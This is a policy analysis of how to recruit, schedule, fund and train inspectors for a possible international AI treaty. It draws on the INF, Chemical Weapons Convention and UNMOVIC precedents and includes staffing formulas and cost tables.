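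Some preparations were unfinished when inspections began. Staff worked 60 to 70 hours a week because the agency had too few people, especially in support and logistics. Tamara Suwalow McKenna, a linguist quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, had taken part in two mock inspections but still worried that she wouldn't know the terminology. At Votkinsk, the inspectors had no permanent housing until April 1989. The X-ray scanner meant to stop the Soviet Union from hiding banned missiles inside permitted ones began working only in March 1990, 20 months after inspections started.

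GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) concluded that an agency needs to identify and hire inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect. The On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) had done so about two and a half months ahead.

An AI inspectorate would struggle to match even that, because OSIA could borrow people the armed forces had spent years training in Russian and missiles. No government is likely to have 200 people who understand AI data centres and speak Chinese. The US State Department plans on about 88 weeks to teach an English speaker professional Mandarin, so the inspectorate would have to recruit interpreters and teach them the technical vocabulary.

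### Chemical inspectors and an uncertain start date

The founders of the OPCW had years to prepare, but they didn't know how many. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 (SIPRI, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997), and a Preparatory Commission then worked on setting up the organisation until 1997 (OPCW, *Preparatory Commission*). The treaty would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification. In 1994 GAO, in another report titled *Arms Control*, thought the treaty could take effect as soon as January 1995. The 65th ratification came on 31 October 1996, and the treaty took effect on 29 April 1997 (OPCW).

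Inspectors hired for January 1995 would have waited about 28 months for their first inspection. The commission had agreed on three-year staff contracts, according to an OPCW index of its documents, so the wait would have taken up most of their first contract.

Late hiring was also a problem. The 180 days left enough time for a 12-week course, but not for recruitment too. When the member states first met in May 1997, the OPCW was still advertising for 39 chemical production specialists for its second training group. The Director-General told governments that recruitment took a considerable time and asked them to circulate the job notices. An international class of 79 trainees started in January 1998, more than eight months after the treaty took effect. According to OPCW (1998), 13 countries hosted parts of the training, including China, Russia and Britain.

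Some preparation was possible much earlier. A working paper for the Conference on Disarmament (1988) acknowledged that nobody could yet calculate the staff required, but concluded that governments would have to exchange information early so that people and equipment could be ready in time. By 1992, delegates to the conference had received a basic course in methods of chemical analysis while they were still negotiating the treaty. Course material costs much less to keep than 79 trained people with no work to do.

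An AI treaty could use the same kind of trigger with a longer delay, perhaps a year from the last required ratification. The school could prepare its lessons and shortlist candidates before that ratification, then make firm job offers once it happened.

### A reserve of inspectors for Iraq

The UN Security Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999, a year after the previous inspectors had left Iraq. Hans Blix took charge in March 2000 and the first training course began that summer, but Iraq didn't admit inspectors until November 2002.

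UNMOVIC coped with the wait by training a reserve. It kept a small permanent staff in New York, while many of its trainees went back to their jobs in governments, laboratories and industry until Blix needed them. The courses covered inspection methods, Iraq's past weapons programmes, and Iraqi history and culture. By late 2002 UNMOVIC could call on a few hundred people.

UNMOVIC had no working base in Iraq, so its staff had to arrange offices, laboratories and air transport after Iraq agreed to let them in. Blix told the Security Council in late January 2003 that about 100 inspectors were in the country. The inspectors left in March, shortly before the American-led invasion.

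A reserve would suit AI inspection well. Its members could keep their technical skills current in their regular jobs, and the inspectorate would pay only for the initial course and a yearly refresher. Members should come from universities, public computing centres and government agencies, because staff seconded from companies would have conflicts of interest.

### How many recruits a year

A full-strength inspectorate only has to replace the people who leave:

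recruits per year = target staff ÷ (average years of service × share who complete training)

Suppose the target is 300 inspectors, who stay for six years on average, and 80% of recruits complete the training. Maintaining that number would require 300 ÷ (6 × 0.8) = 62.5, or about 63 recruits a year, of whom about 50 would graduate.

The target of 300 inspectors is only an illustration, since no treaty exists to set the workload. It would suit a treaty that covered 300 sites and required four visits a year to each, by teams of five who spent five days on a visit, including travel. Those visits would take 30,000 inspector-days a year, or 100 days for each inspector, which is around how much IAEA inspectors travel. If the treaty covered 1,000 sites, the inspectorate would need 1,000 inspectors or far fewer visits to each site.

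The length of service matters as much as the target. If inspectors stayed for only three years, the school would need 125 recruits a year. If 100 of the 300 were chip and machine learning specialists on three-year contracts and the others stayed for six years, it would need about 84. The completion rate matters less. Everyone in the OPCW's 2024 class finished, and at that rate 50 recruits a year would be enough if all inspectors stayed for six years.

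Even a school that trained 63 recruits a year would be large. Its intake would be more than twice the IAEA's in 2016 and three times the 20-person class that OPCW (2004) describes. With a 12-week course, it could train them in four classes of about 16, but it would be teaching for 48 weeks a year.

The formula doesn't work for a new inspectorate. Suppose the school produces 50.4 graduates a year at an even pace, and inspectors leave at a constant rate that gives an average stay of six years. The number serving *t* years after the first graduates start work is

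N(t) = 50.4 × 6 × (1 − e^(−t/6))

This gives about 86 inspectors after two years (302.4 × (1 − 0.717)), about 171 after five and about 245 after ten. If every inspector stayed exactly six years, the number would grow faster, to about 101 after two years and 302 after six, but still too slowly for a treaty that needs 300 people near the start.

To have 300 inspectors after two years, the school would have to take about 220 recruits a year and then cut its intake to 63 a year. Alternatively, it could keep the intake at 63 and borrow about 214 people from governments. If a large first intake all start on the same fixed-term contract, they will all leave together, so the inspectorate should give them contracts of different lengths.

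Borrowing staff makes more sense if the work is heaviest at the beginning, as it was under the INF Treaty. According to Harahan, the United States carried out 244 inspections in the first year, 102 in the second and 75 in the third. The number fell partly because the missiles were destroyed, which left less to inspect. Data centres will continue to expand and replace their chips, so an AI inspectorate should expect a smaller drop. It would still have to check every declared site for the first time, and borrowed staff could do much of that work.

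### What has to happen before the first inspection

The schedule below is an estimate for a first class of 16 to 20 people. It allows six months to hire instructors, based on the IAEA's average time to fill a post. For trainees, it adds four months of vetting, which could take much longer if they need national clearances.

| Step | What must come first | Length | Finished by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job analysis | A decision to start | 3 months | Month 3 |
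| Hiring instructors | Job analysis | 6 months | Month 9 |
| Writing and testing lessons | Instructors and a few servers | 3 months | Month 12 |
| Equipping the mock hall | Job analysis | 9 months | Month 12 |
| Recruiting and vetting trainees | Job analysis | 10 months | Month 13 |
| First class | Lessons, hall and vetted trainees | 3 months | Month 16 |
| Team exercise and designation | First class | 1 month | Month 17 |
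| Supervised visits | Exercise, designation and a treaty in force | 3 months | Month 20 |
| Agreed network taps and power sensors | Job analysis and joint tests | 2 to 3 years | Months 27 to 39 |

The instruments would take longest. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to three years for a tamper-proof monitoring device, and both sides would have to trust the result. The first class shouldn't wait for the instruments, just as OSIA didn't wait for its scanner. Graduates of that class could count chips, examine seals, audit records and interview staff, and learn to use the instruments later.

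Recruiting and vetting determine when the first class can start. Finishing them a month earlier would let it start a month earlier. Finishing them sooner than that would not help unless the lessons and the mock hall were also ready sooner, because both take until month 12.

OSIA was much faster because it borrowed experienced people and rehearsed on existing bases. An AI inspectorate could also start sooner if it borrowed a data centre and used secondees who already have clearances. It would still need time to write the lessons, because nobody has yet done the job of an AI inspector, whereas OSIA's recruits understood missiles before they arrived.

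Under this schedule, the first supervised visits could begin after 17 months. If a treaty allowed inspections 180 days after its last required ratification, work on the school would have to start about 11 months before that ratification. Inspections under the INF Treaty began less than seven months after signature, so a government facing a similar deadline would have to start about ten months before signature.

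### What training would cost

Published accounts of arms control costs rarely separate training from other preparations. The best figures are in the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990), which estimates that the INF Treaty would cost the United States $300 million to $520 million in one-time spending and $35 million to $75 million a year. Prices have risen roughly two and a half times since.

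Equipment and secrecy account for much of the one-time spending. The estimate includes $50 million to $100 million for research and development. The X-ray scanner cost about $40 million, including its development. It reportedly cost about $100 million to protect communications near the Utah plant so that Soviet inspectors couldn't gather unrelated information. By comparison, the budget office expected future treaties to require $250,000 to $1 million per base for physical changes and for planning and practising inspections.

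The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget but depends on governments for much of its training and equipment. Its verification programme had €45.7 million of unfunded work in 2018–2019 and €69.1 million in 2022–2023, an increase of about half (IAEA). These figures exclude the nuclear facilities, equipment and outside experts that governments provide. By January 2026 there were 24 support programmes, including those of the United States, China and Russia (IAEA).

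The table estimates the cost of training 63 AI inspectors a year. The staffing, hardware and vetting figures are assumptions that a planner should replace with actual quotes.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees' pay | 63 people at about $24,000 for 12 weeks | $1.5 million |
| Housing and travel | $200 a day for 84 days each | $1.1 million |
| Instructors, role-players and control team | 24 people at $200,000 each | $4.8 million |
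| Servers and mock hall | $8 million, replaced every four years | $2.0 million |
| Rent, electricity and repairs | A single site | $1.0 million |
| Borrowed data centre | Four exercises at $147,000 | $0.6 million |
| Vetting | $10,000 per recruit | $0.6 million |
| Refresher courses | $5,000 for each of 300 inspectors | $1.5 million |
| **Total** | | **$13.1 million** |

Without the refresher courses, this comes to about $230,000 per graduate. If instructors and hardware cost twice as much as assumed, the total would be about $20 million a year. Even that is less than the salaries of 300 inspectors, estimated earlier at $24 million to $39 million.

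The total leaves out the cost of developing new instruments. If developing them cost as much as it did for the INF Treaty, adjusted for inflation, it would take $125 million to $250 million, enough to run the school for about 10 to 19 years. If a government funds only the school, its well-trained inspectors could lack reliable instruments.

### Should training start before a treaty exists?

The schedule above takes 17 months, but the INF Treaty went from signature to inspections in less than seven. If an AI treaty moved as quickly, governments that waited for a signature to start training would have to send untrained people or postpone inspections for most of a year, which might give a cheating party time to hide chips.

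Early training would also test the methods. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues for joint technical tests before governments commit to positions on an AI treaty. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. Daley acknowledges that the group worked within an established arms control system and that AI can't wait 20 years, and therefore suggests short rounds of testing that could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

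The results of exercises would help negotiators. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. People who had run exercises could at least tell AI negotiators how likely a given number of inspections is to reach a cheating site. If one data centre in 300 is cheating, three random inspections a year have a 1% chance of reaching it and seven have a 2.3% chance, so neither number would be much use without good information about where to look.

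But test results can also make agreement harder. During the test ban debates, opponents cited a real way to muffle an underground explosion but assumed conditions that made it look easy. Daley expects opponents of an AI treaty to treat every possible evasion as proof that verification can't work. Demands for more intrusive inspections would then increase fears of spying, and governments might allow less access in response. Daley proposes disclosing who funds the tests, agreeing on the threats beforehand and having independent teams repeat the work. Sensitive methods could stay secret while the conclusions and uncertainty became public. These steps would help with officials who want to know the answer, but probably not with those who oppose any treaty.

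The main argument for waiting is that nobody knows what inspectors would have to check. Daley gives the example of an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, with no limit on how many chips a country owns. That agreement would need people who can read usage records more than people who can count chips, so a school that had spent three years teaching students to count chips would have prepared them for the wrong treaty.

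Skills would also fade, and graduates without posts would find other work. If certificates for identifying accelerators were valid for one year, someone who waited as long for a post as the chemical inspectors might have would need to retrain at least twice.

These are good arguments against training hundreds of people now, but they don't apply to a small core programme. It would cost about $4.2 million a year: $2.4 million for twelve staff, $1 million for a half-size mock hall, $0.3 million for housing and travel for 20 part-time trainees (assuming their employers continued to pay them), and perhaps $0.5 million for one larger exercise. If there were a 5% chance of a treaty each year, the average wait would be 20 years, and the core programme would cost about $84 million in that time, while the full school would cost about $262 million. At a 20% chance per year, the average wait would be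 five years, and the totals would be about $21 million and $66 million.

The core programme is worth starting now because it would complete most of the steps that come before the first class and maintain a reserve of potential instructors. The large intake should wait until negotiators have agreed on what inspectors will check and a start date is foreseeable.

### What to teach now, and who could pay

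The early courses should concentrate on skills that inspectors would need under several kinds of treaty.

| Training | Limits on chips | Rules for training runs | Required evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access, evidence, interviewing and reports | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Auditing records | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Identifying chips, sampling and seals | Essential | Useful | Occasionally useful |
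| Power measurement, network taps and recomputation | Occasionally useful | Essential | Useful for confirming which model is running |
| Judging tests of dangerous capabilities | Not needed | Occasionally useful | Essential |

The skills in the top two rows are useful for any of these treaties and go out of date slowly. Chip identification is also worth teaching early, because graduates could use it before a treaty exists. Belfield suggests that domestic regulators could eventually inspect data centres for tampering, and that these inspections would also help detect smuggling.

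National governments are the most likely early funders, since they could use the specialists straight away. GAO found that implementing a treaty requires adequate start-up money before ratification, but CBO warned that Congress may not want to fund implementation before approving the treaty, which could leave agencies to pay from other budgets. A government could avoid this problem by funding the core programme as part of export control, cybersecurity or AI testing, because all three need it anyway.

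Once countries sign a treaty, a preparatory commission could take over the cost of training. The preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban had similar duties, which included recruiting and training technical staff. For AI, member states should pay for compulsory courses through regular contributions. Donors could fund extra exercises and equipment, where a late payment would do less damage.

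Companies and foundations could contribute too. The IAEA is looking for donors who will commit to long-term funding for training, and is considering a fund that could accept money from private companies. An AI school could accept company money through a similar fund as long as donors had no say in the syllabus, the instructors or the test results. A small fee on AI chips would be more dependable than donations. If the fee applied to a million accelerators a year, about $13 per chip would pay for the whole school.
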